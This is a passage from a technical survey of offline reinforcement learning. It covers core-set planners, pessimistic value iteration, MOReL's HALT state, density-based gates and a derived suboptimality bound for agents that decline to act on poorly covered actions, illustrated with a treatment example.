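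The prediction error also depends on the size of the core set. If the estimate at each of N core pairs is within θ of the truth, then the prediction for any pair in the known set is off by at most b√λ + θ√N. With 168 core pairs, estimation errors grow by a factor of at most 13. With a simulator, the planner can make θ arbitrarily small by running more rollouts, so such a loose threshold is enough.

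The theorem's requirements are polynomial in all the relevant quantities but far from practical. With d = 10, γ = 0.9, b = 10 and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem prescribes about 13 trillion rollouts from each core pair to find a policy within 1 of the best, where returns can be at most 10. A proof has to cover the worst case, so this number doesn't show how many rollouts an ordinary problem needs.

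Checking every action is also slow when there are many. Ten machines with five settings each have nearly ten million joint actions. Tkachuk and colleagues instead use a solver that finds the action with the highest linear score, but this increases their suboptimality bound by a factor of √d when the values are only approximately linear.

### Virtual policy iteration

Policy iteration alternates between estimating a policy's values and improving the policy. Standard theorems show that it finds a good policy if each round of estimates is accurate to within some η for all state-action pairs. Confident MC-LSPI has accurate estimates only inside the known set, so these theorems do not apply to it directly.

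Yin and colleagues get round this by imagining a second planner that nobody could build. It uses regression estimates inside the known set, as the real planner does, and the true action values outside it. Its estimates are therefore accurate everywhere, and the standard theorems show that its final policy is nearly optimal.

The proof then links the two planners by letting their simulators return the same next state whenever they receive the same query. Consider the real planner's last pass, the one without a restart. In that pass it never meets a pair outside the known set, so the imaginary planner never gets to use its extra knowledge. Both see the same rollouts and fit the same weights. From the initial state, the values of their final policies differ by at most 2η, and the real policy's suboptimality there is at most

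8η/(1 − γ)² + 2γ^(I−2)/(1 − γ)²,

where I is the number of policies in a pass. The second term vanishes as I grows. With γ = 0.9 the first term is 800η, which explains much of the enormous number of rollouts.

The argument relies on rollouts of the policies under study. The planner uses them to identify the states a policy reaches, and any unfamiliar action in those states triggers a restart before planning finishes.

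### CAPI-QPI-Plan

*Confident Approximate Policy Iteration for Efficient Local Planning in q^π-realizable MDPs* (Weisz, György and colleagues, 2022) introduces CAPI-QPI-Plan, a planner that avoids the wasted work of restarting from scratch at every discovery. The planner keeps a sequence of policies, each with its own core set. A newly discovered pair enters the first core set and moves up the sequence as the planner measures its value under each policy. Once a core set covers a state, meaning that every action there passes the gate, the corresponding policy never changes in that state. Rollouts that stay within covered states therefore remain valid, and the planner can keep them.

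The planner also switches from its current action to another only when the estimated gain is more than 2ω, where ω is the maximum error in its estimates. Each switch is therefore a real improvement, so no update can make the policy worse. In ordinary policy iteration, estimation errors can cause a loss proportional to the square of the horizon 1/(1 − γ), but with this rule the loss is proportional to the horizon itself.

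The gain is easiest to see when action values are only approximately linear, with an error of up to ζ. Leaving out logarithms, the bounds are:

| | Simulator queries | Suboptimality |
|---|---|---|
| Confident MC-LSPI | d²/(ζ²(1 − γ)⁴) | ζ√d/(1 − γ)² |
| CAPI-QPI-Plan | d/(ζ²(1 − γ)⁴) | ζ√d/(1 − γ) |

For d = 10 and γ = 0.9, both bounds are ten times smaller for CAPI-QPI-Plan, but its final policy takes more memory to store and more computation to run. Weisz and colleagues also prove that any planner with a substantially better suboptimality guarantee would need exponentially many queries.

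*Confident Natural Policy Gradient for Local Planning in q_π-realizable Constrained MDPs* (Tian, Yang and Szepesvári, 2024) extends the approach to problems with a safety constraint, such as keeping a second kind of return above a set level. It too can guarantee accurate estimates only in covered states.

### Learning without a simulator

Ke, Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Frozen Policy Iteration* that the earlier planners need to return to the same state many times. In the real world, an agent with random starting states might never see the same state twice. Their algorithm learns online without a simulator under the same linearity assumption, but it requires that each action in a given state always lead to the same next state.

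In a covered state, the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value. In any other state, it chooses an action that fails the gate. After the episode, the algorithm finds the last step at which the agent took such an action and stores the return from that step onwards. All later states in the episode were covered, and the algorithm freezes the policy in covered states, so the stored return stays correct as learning continues. Over T episodes, the total shortfall against the best policy is of order √(d²H⁶T), up to logarithmic factors.

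So an agent in this setting doesn't need a simulator, but it still has to try the unfamiliar actions, which an offline agent can't do either.

### Core sets from a fixed dataset

An offline agent can still build a core set from its log by going through the logged pairs in order and keeping each pair that fails the gate given the pairs kept so far. The same determinant argument bounds the number of pairs it keeps. With ten features, λ = 0.01 and a threshold of 1, the agent keeps at most 99 pairs, however long the log is.

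Since the agent has the whole log in advance, it can also use a better selection procedure, which *Norm-Agnostic Linear Bandits* (2022) describes for a fixed collection of vectors. The procedure first picks at most 2d vectors that are extreme in one new direction after another, then keeps adding the vector with the highest score until no squared score exceeds 1. The total number of vectors picked is of order d log d and does not depend on λ.

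A core set drawn from a log is a poorer basis for decisions than the whole log. In the two-feature example with 100 copies of (1, 0), 4 copies of (0, 1), λ = 1 and τ = 0.4, the agent keeps 6 copies of the first vector and all 4 of the second, so the core set has 10 entries instead of 104. The score of (0.6, 0.8) rises from 0.36 to 0.42, which is above τ, so the gate blocks an action that it would have allowed with the full log.

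Discarding the entries outside the core set also makes the agent's value estimates less reliable. A planner can average thousands of rollouts at each core pair, but a logged pair usually comes with a single noisy outcome, so the agent has to average across entries to reduce the noise. The d × d data matrix takes the same amount of memory for any number of entries, so there is little reason to compute the scores from a subset.

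*Fewer May Be Better* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) selects a subset of logged episodes for a different purpose, to train better policies with less computation. Its method, ReDOR, uses each episode's gradient, the direction in which training on that episode would change a neural network's weights. ReDOR repeatedly adds the episode whose gradient best accounts for the part of the full dataset's gradient still missing from the subset. On D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, training on the subsets improved the learned policies and reduced computation.

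ReDOR also favours episodes with high returns, which may help training but is a bad way to decide what the data cover, because the only record of an unusual treatment might be an episode that went badly. *Offline Behavioral Data Selection* (2025) reviews methods that select data by spread in feature space, training loss or gradients, and concludes that these methods struggle to shrink offline datasets without making the policy worse. Neither paper uses its subset to decide when an agent should refuse to act.

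### Why the count does not limit refusals after deployment

The lemma limits the number of unfamiliar vectors only if each one is added to the data. A deployed agent that never updates has a fixed data matrix, so an action that fails the gate will keep failing it.

The log does limit refusals in one case. Suppose the K logged vectors are independent draws from some distribution, and the deployed agent meets a new vector from the same distribution. If we add the new vector to the log, its ridge leverage score is u²/(1 + u²), where u is its score before joining. The K + 1 leverage scores add up to at most d, and the new vector's is no larger on average than any other. By Markov's inequality, the chance that it fails the gate is therefore at most

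d(1 + τ²)/(τ²(K + 1)).

For ten features, 10,000 logged vectors and τ = 0.4, the bound is below 1%. But it applies to actions chosen as the logged policy would choose them, for the same mix of patients. The actions an offline agent prefers can have very different features.

In the toy treatment records, with λ = 1, a treated patient with a kidney impairment of 0.5 scores at least 0.5, because the log has no such cases. A gate with τ = 0.4 therefore blocks the drug. If one patient in ten has this degree of impairment, the gate will block it for about 1,000 of the next 10,000 patients.

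If the agent could treat such patients and add the results to its data, three would be enough to bring the score below 0.4, provided the log covers the other features well. Retraining on new records won't stop the refusals if the physicians who take over also withhold the drug, because those records won't contain any treated cases either.

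## How does refusing differ from penalising uncertainty?

A gate rules out every action whose uncertainty score is above a threshold. A pessimistic agent instead multiplies the same score by β, subtracts this penalty from the action's estimated value and picks the action with the highest result. It can still pick an unfamiliar action, but only if that action's estimated value exceeds each alternative's by more than the difference in their penalties.

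In the five-action bandit with β = 2 and λ close to zero, the penalty is 0.2 for each of the four well-sampled actions and 2 for the action with a single observation. The agent picks that action about 3% of the time instead of 46%. Its estimate of the chosen action's value averages −0.09 instead of 0.45, which is a slight underestimate because the true value is 0.

### Pessimistic value iteration

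Jin and colleagues extend this rule to problems with many steps in an algorithm called pessimistic value iteration (PEVI). It works backwards from the last step and sets V̂_{H+1} to 0, because no reward follows the end of the episode. At each step h, from H down to 1, it does four things:

1. **Regression.** It builds the data matrix Λ_h from the feature vectors logged at step h, and fits weights ŵ_h by ridge regression to the targets r + V̂_{h+1}(s′).
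2. **Subtraction.** It computes φ(s,a)ᵀŵ_h − β·u_h(s,a), where u_h is the uncertainty score from Λ_h.
3. **Clipping.** It raises negative results to 0 and lowers results above H − h + 1 to that number, since rewards between 0 and 1 cannot add up to more in the remaining steps. The outcome is the estimate Q̂_h(s,a).
4. **Greedy choice.** In each state, the learned policy π̂ takes the action with the highest Q̂_h. That highest value becomes V̂_h(s) and enters the regression for the step before.

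Online learners often add β·u instead of subtracting it.

To see what the penalty does, suppose the fitted weights are 0.5 and 0.7 in the two-feature example, which has 100 copies of (1, 0), 4 copies of (0, 1) and β = 2.75.

| Feature vector | Estimated reward | Penalty | Remainder | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| (0, 1) | 0.70 | 1.23 | −0.53 | 0 |
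| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.86 | 1.00 | −0.14 | 0 |

Without the penalty the agent would choose (0.6, 0.8), and with it the agent chooses (1, 0).

In problems with more than one step, the penalty also affects earlier decisions. A state where every action is poorly covered gets a low V̂, so the agent tends to avoid actions that lead there.

### How the penalty removes overestimation

To see why this works, write ι_h(s,a) for the amount by which the estimate falls short of its target:

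ι_h(s,a) = E[r + V̂_{h+1}(s′) | s,a] − Q̂_h(s,a).

A negative ι means that the estimate is too high. Over H steps, the three-part split from the bandit becomes

SubOpt(π̂) = −Σ_h E_π̂[ι_h] + Σ_h E_π*[ι_h] + Σ_h E_π*[Q̂_h(s_h, π*) − Q̂_h(s_h, π̂)].

Here E_π is the average over the states and actions that policy π visits, and Q̂_h(s, π) is the estimate for the action π takes in state s.

The proof adds and subtracts the agent's estimate V̂_1, which splits the suboptimality into (V^π* − V̂_1) + (V̂_1 − V^π̂). By the definition of ι, V̂_h equals the expected reward of π̂'s action plus the expected V̂_{h+1}, minus ι_h. The true value of π̂ obeys the same equation without ι_h. Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves −ι_h plus the expected difference at the next step, and repeating this to the end of the episode gives −Σ_h E_π̂[ι_h] for the second bracket. The same procedure along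 the path of π* turns the first bracket into the other two sums. One of them compares Q̂ values because π* may take a different action from the one that defines V̂_h.

The sum over π̂'s path is the harmful part. If β·u is at least as large as every regression error, the fitted value exceeds its target by at most β·u, so subtracting β·u brings it to or below the target. Clipping at 0 cannot raise it above the target, which is never negative. Hence ι is never negative, and the sum over π̂'s path adds nothing to the suboptimality.

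The comparison of Q̂ values adds nothing either, because π̂ always takes the action with the highest Q̂. That leaves the underestimation along the path of π*. The fitted value may be up to β·u too low, and the penalty lowers it by another β·u, so ι is at most 2β·u and

SubOpt(π̂) ≤ 2β Σ_h E_π*[u_h(s_h, a_h)].

This holds with probability at least 1 − ξ when β is set to the value Jin and colleagues derive for linear MDPs, which is of order dH up to logarithmic factors.

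Errors still lower the agent's return, but only those on the best policy's path. The argument also shows that V̂_1 never exceeds the true value of the learned policy, so the analyst has a guaranteed minimum return before deployment.

### The rate and the lower bound

The bound needs no assumption about coverage, but it may be useless if the log never covers a direction that the best policy uses.

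Suppose instead that the log covers the best path, in the sense that for some constant c > 0 the matrix

Λ_h − I − cK·E_π*[φφᵀ]

has no negative eigenvalue at any step. The data then grow in proportion to the number of logged trajectories K in every direction that the best policy uses. The average squared score along its path is at most d/(cK), so the average score is at most √(d/(cK)). Adding this up over H steps and multiplying by 2β gives a suboptimality of order

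d^(3/2)·H²/√K,

up to logarithms. Halving the bound takes four times as many episodes. If the features on the best path span only a few directions, d^(3/2) improves to d.

Jin and colleagues also prove that the sum of scores is unavoidable. For any algorithm, there is a linear MDP and a log for which the expected ratio

SubOpt / Σ_h E_π*[u_h]

is at least a fixed positive constant. In their hard case, the agent makes one decision that matters. Each action leads with some unknown probability to a good state, which pays 1 at every remaining step, and otherwise to a bad state, which pays nothing. Two actions are candidates for the best, and the others are no better than the worse of these two. If the log holds n trials of each candidate, no method can reliably tell them apart when their probabilities differ by about 1/√n. A wrong choice then costs about H/√n, and the scores on the best path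 also add up to about H/√n.

The upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of order β. Part of this gap comes from using the largest possible return to bound the noise. The noise in the regression targets is much smaller than H when all likely next states are worth about the same. Krishnamurthy, Gangwani and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Uncertainty Propagation in Offline RL*, credit Yin and Wang (2021) with bounds that use the variance of the next state's value instead. These bounds are called instance-dependent because they are tighter on easier problems.

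### Covering one policy instead of all

Single-policy coverage means that the log covers the path of the comparison policy. An agent that simply maximises its estimates needs all-policy coverage, meaning enough data on every policy it might choose, because an inflated estimate for any of them could lead the agent to choose it.

All-policy coverage can be impossible. Jiang and Xie give the example of a tree in which every sequence of actions leads to a different place. With two actions at each of 20 steps, there are about a million paths, so even if the logged episodes are spread evenly, only about a millionth of them follow any given path. The coverage ratio for a path is one divided by its share of the episodes, which is about a million here, and the error bound grows with the square root of that ratio, about 1,000. If half of the logged episodes follow the best path, the ratio for that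 path is 2, and a pessimistic agent doesn't need the log to cover the other paths.

PEVI's bound holds for any comparison policy, because its derivation never uses the fact that π* is the best policy. The bound therefore limits how much worse the learned policy can be than any policy the data cover, even if the data don't cover the best one. If a single fixed policy produced the log, the data cover that policy automatically, so the learned policy can be worse than it only by an amount that shrinks as 1/√K.

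Jiang and Xie also describe a form of pessimism that needs less coverage than PEVI. It rates a policy by the lowest return predicted by any value function that fits the data, rather than penalising each action. With linear features, the bound depends on the score of the policy's average feature vector. For the earlier policy that mixes (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) equally, that score is 0.06, while PEVI's bound uses the score of each individual action, which is 0.36.

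This method is harder to compute because it has to search over whole policies. An efficient version alternates between finding the lowest-value function for the current policy and gradually shifting the policy towards actions to which that function gives high values. PEVI is simpler, but its proof needs a stronger assumption. Subtracting the penalty makes V̂ non-linear, so the proof has to assume that the regression is correct for targets built from any function of the next state. Jiang and Xie show that with linear features this is the same as assuming a linear MDP.

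### Penalising only what the decision affects

PEVI passes the penalties from later steps back to earlier ones in full. Krishnamurthy and colleagues argue that this can be needlessly cautious, and give the example of a shop's search engine. The state is a customer's query and the action is the product the engine recommends. If the customer's next query has nothing to do with the recommendation, uncertainty about that query should not affect what the engine recommends.

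They look at the gain from departing from the logged policy at a single step, with the policy for later steps already fixed. The usual confidence interval for this gain bounds the two policies' values separately and so counts the uncertainty about later steps twice, even when both policies lead to the same next states. Their method first estimates how much an action shifts the next state:

Δ(s′ | s,a) = P(s′ | s,a) − P_b(s′ | s),

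where P_b is the probability under the logged policy. It then rates each action by

Q̂(s,a) − b(s,a) − Σ_s′ |Δ̂(s′ | s,a)|·(V̂⁺(s′) − V̂⁻(s′)).

The term b is the penalty for the current step, and V̂⁺ and V̂⁻ are optimistic and pessimistic estimates of the next state's value. If an action does not shift the next state, the last term is zero and uncertainty from later steps is not included.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested the method on a small problem with two chains of three states. One of the three actions gives the highest immediate reward but moves the agent from the better chain to the worse one, and the logged policy took it 80% of the time. With little data, their method did worse than PEVI because it disfavours actions that shift the next state, and the best policy here needs such a shift. With more data, it overtook PEVI. On a grid world, where actions strongly affect the next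 state, the two performed about equally. These toy problems are only weak evidence, but the results fit the theory that the gain is larger when actions affect the next state less.

### Is pessimism optimal?

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dispute that theory singles out pessimism. They study bandits in which the log holds n_i observations of action i, and rules that pick the action with the highest

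μ̂_i + α/√n_i.

A negative α makes the rule pessimistic, while a positive α makes it optimistic, so it favours unfamiliar actions. With α = 0, it picks the action with the highest estimate.

One way to compare the rules is by their worst-case suboptimality over all bandits with the same counts. No rule can get this much below 1/√n_min, where n_min is the smallest count. Every α, positive or negative, whose size is at most the width of the usual confidence interval achieves that order up to a logarithmic factor. All these rules are therefore minimax optimal in the sense that no other rule has a substantially better worst case.

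The rules come out equal because the rarely tried action may be the best one or a bad one, and no rule does well in both cases. The table gives the average suboptimality for α = −2, 0 and 2, using the same logged data from the five-action bandit but different true means.

| | Pessimistic | Highest estimate | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth action is worth 0.8, the others 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
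| Fifth action is worth 0.2, the others 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.14 | 0.52 |

The optimistic agent does well in the first row because it can tell from the log that four actions are poor, so it takes the remaining one. Picking the highest estimate is never the best of the three here, but its worst result is the least bad.

Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule can be close to the best on every bandit. Their proof uses two mirror-image bandits: action 1 is better in one and action 2 in the other. A rule that favours action 1 makes very few mistakes on the bandit where that action is better, and more on the other. A rule that favours neither action has the best worst case over the pair, but on each bandit it does worse than the rule that favours the better action, by a factor that grows without limit as n_min increases.

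The same paper defends pessimism. A pessimistic agent does well if the log has plenty of data on one good action, whereas an optimistic agent needs plenty of data on all the worse ones. If the log covers a random five of ten actions very well and has one observation of each of the others, pessimism has a smaller error bound than optimism with probability at least 251/252. In simulations with many actions, pessimism was the best of the three rules on nearly every bandit. With two actions, pessimism and optimism each did best about half the time.

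Xiao and colleagues then divide a rule's suboptimality by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value when that action is known. On this scale, the pessimistic rule's worst case grows at most like the square root of the logarithm of the amount of data, while the other two rules can do arbitrarily worse. The lower bound of Jin and colleagues uses a similar ratio, with the scores on the best path as the divisor, so the two papers do not contradict each other. Pessimism is close to optimal if we judge an agent leniently for missing a good action that the log barely covers. That leniency is reasonable for an untested treatment, but it is a value judgement rather than a statistical requirement.

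Jiang and Xie add that a pessimistic agent maximises its worst-case return, which is different from minimising its worst-case suboptimality, or how far it could fall short of the best action. Suppose the data show only that action 1 is worth between 0.4 and 0.6 and action 2 between 0 and 1. A pessimistic agent picks action 1, because its worst-case return is 0.4 rather than 0. But either action could turn out to be 0.6 worse than the other, whereas choosing between them by coin toss limits the expected shortfall to 0.3. Jiang and Xie recommend judging an algorithm by the measure it is designed to optimise.

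A third aim is to improve on a policy already in use, called the reference policy. *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues, 2023) presents ARMOR, an algorithm that looks for the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over the reference policy across all models of the environment that fit the data. Copying the reference policy gives an advantage of 0 under every model, so the learned policy is never worse than the reference, provided the true model is among those considered.

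The ARMOR paper gives the example of a row of five cells with the agent in the middle. The log contains only moves to the left, which end in a reward of 0.1. The reference policy always goes right, which leads to a reward of 1 that the log does not contain. An ordinary pessimistic method learns to go left. ARMOR learns to go right, because in some model that fits the data the reference policy does very well, and only copying it avoids doing worse. This helps if the reference policy is good, as it is in the example, but a guarantee of doing no worse than a bad policy is of little use.

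### An agent that always acts

All of these agents choose an action in every state, including those where every action is unfamiliar. Suppose a patient arrives for whom treating and not treating both have an uncertainty score of 0.6. The two penalties are equal, so unless clipping changes the penalised values, a pessimistic agent makes the same choice as it would from the same estimates without a penalty. A gate with τ = 0.4 blocks both options and passes the decision to a physician. PEVI's low value for such a state may keep the agent from steering a patient into it, but does not help when a patient is already in that state on arrival.

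Large penalties don't make the agent stop either. Jin and colleagues' formula gives a β of about 9,000 for the diuretic study's 243 features, 8 steps and 36,570 hospital stays, if the formula's unspecified constant is 1, ξ is 5% and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Even if every stay had the same feature vector of length 1, the penalty for that vector would be about 47, while the largest possible return is 8. Clipping would set the value of every action with a vector of that length to 0, and the agent's choice among them would depend on how the programmer breaks ties. A much smaller β would avoid this, but the proof would no longer apply.

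The penalty has an advantage when only some of the actions are unfamiliar. Suppose a familiar action has an estimated value of 3 and a penalty of 0.5, and an unfamiliar one has an estimated value of 8 and a penalty of 4. The pessimistic agent takes the unfamiliar action. If the penalties bound the errors, this is the right choice, because the unfamiliar action is worth at least 4 and the familiar one at most 3.5. An agent with a gate that blocks the unfamiliar action loses this gain, because the gate ignores the estimated values.

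A designer could also add "ask a physician" as an action. The pessimistic agent would then ask whenever the lower bounds of all the other actions fell below the value of asking. The designer would have to assign asking a value in the same units as the reward, whereas a gate requires only a threshold on the score.

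## What does a gate guarantee about the learned policy?

A gate limits the error in the value estimates that the agent acts on, but it may also block actions that a better policy would take. Guarantees for gated agents therefore have two main terms. One is the estimation error inside the known set, the state-action pairs that pass the gate. The other is the return that a comparison policy earns after leaving that set, which the gated agent may have to give up. Bounds of this form exist for several kinds of gate, and a similar bound follows for the uncertainty score in a linear MDP.

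### MOReL and the HALT state

*MOReL* (Kidambi et al., 2020) builds the gate into a model of the environment. The algorithm first estimates the transition probabilities from the log, and a detector then sorts state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is known if the learner can guarantee that the estimate P̂(·|s,a) is within α of the true P(·|s,a) in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any event. The estimate may also be this accurate for an unknown pair, but the learner can't guarantee it.

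In the altered model, transitions from known pairs follow P̂. Every unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and where it receives a reward of −κ at every step. The agent then plans in this model with any standard method.

Suppose that rewards lie between −R and R, that a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times its size, and that κ = R. Let T be the step at which a policy first takes an unknown pair in the real environment, or infinity if it never does. Up to that step, the policy's returns in the altered model and in the real environment differ only through errors in P̂ and in the estimated starting states. From then on, the altered model pays −R/(1 − γ) in total, while the real environment pays at most R/(1 − γ). Halting therefore lowers the policy's estimated return by at most

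(2R/(1 − γ)) · E[γ^T].

It never raises the estimate, because HALT pays the lowest possible reward. So apart from model error, the altered model never overrates a policy, and it underrates the best policy by at most the halting term. Together these two facts give

SubOpt ≤ ε_plan + 4R·D/(1 − γ) + 4γR·α/(1 − γ)² + (2R/(1 − γ)) · E[γ^T],

where T now belongs to the best policy, ε_plan is the planning error and D is the total variation distance between the true and estimated starting states.

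With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, returns lie between −10 and 10, and a model error of α = 0.001 contributes 0.36 to the bound. If the best policy takes an unknown pair at the start of 5% of episodes, the last term is 1.0. If it takes that pair only after 20 steps, the term falls to 0.12. More data of the same kind shrinks D and α towards zero, but the last term remains if the log never covers what the best policy does.

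Kidambi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this loss in general. Their example is a chain of states in which only the last state gives a reward. One action in each state leads forward, and for most of the chain the log contains no data that identifies it. With γ = 0.99, the best policy crosses the chain in about 46 steps. In the worst case, a policy learned from the log needs at least 10,000 steps on average, and by then discounting has reduced the reward to almost nothing. If the best policy spends a small discounted share ε of its time on state-action pairs missing from the log, the unavoidable loss is of order Rε/(1 − γ)², up to a logarithmic factor. MOReL's bound has the same order in the limit of unlimited data.

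Kidambi and colleagues also show that the learned policy is nearly as good as the logged policy once the log is large enough, because every pair that the logged policy visits is then known. The required number of episodes grows at least as fast as the inverse square of the rarest pair's share of visits. If that share is one in a thousand, the log needs at least a constant times a million episodes.

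The theorems leave open how to build the detector, since nobody can compute the distance to an unknown P. In experiments, Kidambi and colleagues train four neural networks on the log and mark a pair as unknown if their next-state predictions differ by more than a tuned threshold. The theorem would apply only if small disagreement guaranteed a small model error, which it does not. *Offline Learning for Planning* (Angelotti, Drougard and Chanel, 2020) calls the choice of good error estimators crucial and warns that a guaranteed minimum return is uninformative if the penalty behind it is very large.

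### Gates on density

Other gates test how often the log contains a state-action pair, not how accurate a model is there. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) estimates the density μ̂(s,a) of the logged data and accepts a pair only if μ̂(s,a) ≥ b. Its algorithms, MBS-PI and MBS-QI, are versions of policy iteration and value iteration that count the value of every rejected pair as 0. Returns in this setting lie between 0 and some V_max, so 0 is the most pessimistic value possible.

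The test uses the joint density of the state and action. Several earlier methods tested only the probability of the action given the state, which is unreliable in rare states. Suppose a log of 10,000 steps contains a state twice, with the same action both times. The estimated probability of the action given the state is 1, so the earlier test accepts the pair based on only two observations. Its joint density is 0.0002, so Liu and colleagues' test would reject it at b = 0.001. In two small problems built around such rare events, their algorithms found the best policy more reliably than the earlier methods.

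If the density estimate is exact and the candidate value functions and policies are rich enough, MBS-PI's suboptimality against a comparison policy is, after many iterations, at most of order

(U/b) · V_max · √(log(N/δ)/n) / (1 − γ)³ + V_max·ε/(1 − γ).

Here n is the number of logged transitions, N is the number of candidate value functions times the number of candidate policies, and δ is the probability of failure. U is an upper limit on the density of any pair under any policy, and ε is the discounted share of time that the comparison policy spends on rejected pairs. Raising b reduces the first term but makes the gate reject more pairs, so ε stays the same or rises. For MBS-QI, the first term grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ) instead of the cube, but the bound has an extra term for how far the comparison policy is from being the best choice among the accepted pairs.

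Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, go back to the probability of the action given the state. Their method, SPOT, starts from an operator that looks ahead only to actions the logged policy π_b takes with probability above ε:

(T_ε Q)(s,a) = E[ r + γ · max Q(s′,a′) ], with the maximum over actions a′ for which π_b(a′|s′) > ε.

Repeating this update leads to the best values available under the restriction. They differ from the unrestricted best values by at most α(ε)/(1 − γ), where α(ε) is the largest change that the restriction makes to a single update of the best values.

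This bound covers only the loss caused by the gate, not estimation error. It is also a worst case over all state-action pairs, so a single state in which the best action is rare can determine α(ε), even if the best policy almost never visits that state. The bounds for MOReL and MBS-PI instead weight each rejected pair by how often the comparison policy uses it.

In practice, Wu and colleagues replace the restriction at every state with a constraint on the average log-density over the dataset, which they then turn into a penalty. A policy can satisfy the average constraint while taking very unusual actions in a few states, so the trained agent no longer has a gate.

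### How much can leaving the known set cost?

The last term in Liu and colleagues' bound can exceed the largest possible loss. With γ = 0.9, V_max = 10 and ε = 0.2, it is 20, although no policy can lose more than 10. Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, make this objection and extend it to MOReL. It applies to the version of MOReL's bound that uses the share of time spent on unknown pairs, but not to the version that uses the hitting time T, because that version never exceeds 2R/(1 − γ), the range of possible returns.

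Yin and Wang prove a tighter result for tabular problems with a fixed horizon H. Their agent treats a state-action pair as unknown only if it never appears in the log. In their analysis, an unknown pair gives 0 reward and leads to an absorbing state that also gives 0 reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, the loss from leaving the known pairs is then the expected number of steps that remain when the best policy first takes an unknown pair, counting that step. This number lies between 0 and H. In their example, a doctor gives every patient the same treatment, so adding more patients to the log does not reduce the loss from never having seen the alternatives.

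The survey *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls such terms off-support gaps. They vanish when the log covers everything the best policy does.

*On Instance-Dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Nguyen-Tang, Yin and colleagues, 2022) extends the absorbing-state argument to linear MDPs. Its bound combines an off-support gap with the uncertainty scores of the logged vectors. But its gate tests support, so the learner has to know which actions the logged policy could have taken in each state and may choose only among those. In the two-feature example, the learner would have to reject (0.6, 0.8), as a density test does.

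### A bound for the uncertainty score

A gate on the uncertainty score can accept such a vector. MOReL's theorem requires an accurate estimate of the whole next-state distribution, so it does not cover this case directly. When states vary continuously, a linear model fitted to a log puts all its probability on the next states in that log, so the total variation distance between its predicted distribution and the true one is as large as possible. But the agent needs only an accurate estimate of expected return, and the uncertainty score measures how accurate that estimate is.

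The following bound is a derivation from known lemmas, mostly those of Jin and colleagues, and not a published theorem. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, an episode has H steps, and a refusal ends the episode, so the agent earns nothing more. The agent works backwards through the steps as PEVI does, with two changes:

1. It subtracts no penalty, so Q̂_h(s,a) is the fitted value φ(s,a)ᵀŵ_h, clipped to lie between 0 and H − h + 1.
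2. In each state, the learned policy π̂ takes the action with the highest Q̂_h among those with u_h(s,a) ≤ τ. If no action passes, V̂_h(s) is 0 and the agent stops.

Stopping is never better than acting here because no reward is negative. If rewards could be negative, stopping might look better than a familiar treatment with negative rewards. To prevent this, MOReL gives its HALT state the lowest possible reward.

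**The error of one estimate.** In a linear MDP, the expected target E[r + V̂_{h+1}(s′) | s,a] is linear in the features for any V̂_{h+1}, so the linear model still holds with the gate. If β is large enough, the regression error is at most β·u_h(s,a). Pairs that pass the gate have u_h(s,a) ≤ τ, so their error is at most βτ. Clipping the estimate to between 0 and H − h + 1 cannot increase the error, because the expected target lies in that range.

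**The learned policy.** In a state where π̂ acts, the difference V̂_h − V_h^π̂ equals the error of one estimate plus the expected difference at the next step. In a state where π̂ stops, both values are 0. Adding up at most H errors gives

V̂_1 − V^π̂ ≤ Hβτ.

**The comparison policy inside the known set.** Take any comparison policy π, and let π_τ be the policy that copies π but stops as soon as π would take a pair outside the known set. Whenever π_τ takes an action, that action passes the gate, so the agent considered it too. V̂_h is therefore at least the estimate for that action, which is at most βτ below its expected target. Where π_τ stops, its value is 0, and V̂_h is never lower than that. Adding up over the steps as before gives

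V^π_τ − V̂_1 ≤ Hβτ.

**The cost of leaving.** The policies π and π_τ behave identically until π first leaves the known set. If that happens at step t, π can earn at most H − t + 1 from then on, while π_τ earns nothing. Write p(τ) for the exit probability, the chance that π leaves the known set at some point in an episode. Then

V^π − V^π_τ ≤ Σ_t P(first exit at step t)·(H − t + 1) ≤ H·p(τ).

The sum in the middle is the same expected number of remaining steps as in Yin and Wang's result. Adding the three inequalities gives

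V^π − V^π̂ ≤ 2Hβτ + H·p(τ).

The left side is the suboptimality of the learned policy relative to π. Lowering the threshold reduces the first term and either raises the second or leaves it unchanged. Since β grows in proportion to H, the first term grows as H²τ, as the model-error term in MOReL's bound grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ).

### Why the hard cut-off needs separate data

The regression targets contain V̂_{h+1}, which the agent estimates from the same log. Jin and colleagues handle this dependence for a penalised agent with a grid argument. A small change in the fitted weights or in the data matrix changes V̂ only slightly in every state, so some function in a finite grid always lies close to V̂.

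This argument fails for a hard cut-off. If one action in a state has an estimated value of 8 and a score exactly equal to τ, and every other action fails the gate, then V̂ is 8 in that state. The slightest change in the data matrix can push the score above τ, and V̂ drops to 0. If feature vectors vary continuously, almost any change in the matrix can have this effect in some state, so no finite grid contains a function close to V̂ in all states.

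Yin and Wang's proof for the tabular case relies on estimating the transitions at step h from the data at that step, and V̂_{h+1} only from data at later steps. This separation is not quite enough with a hard gate, because the gate at step h + 1 depends on the vectors logged at that step, and those vectors belong to the states that the transitions at step h led to.

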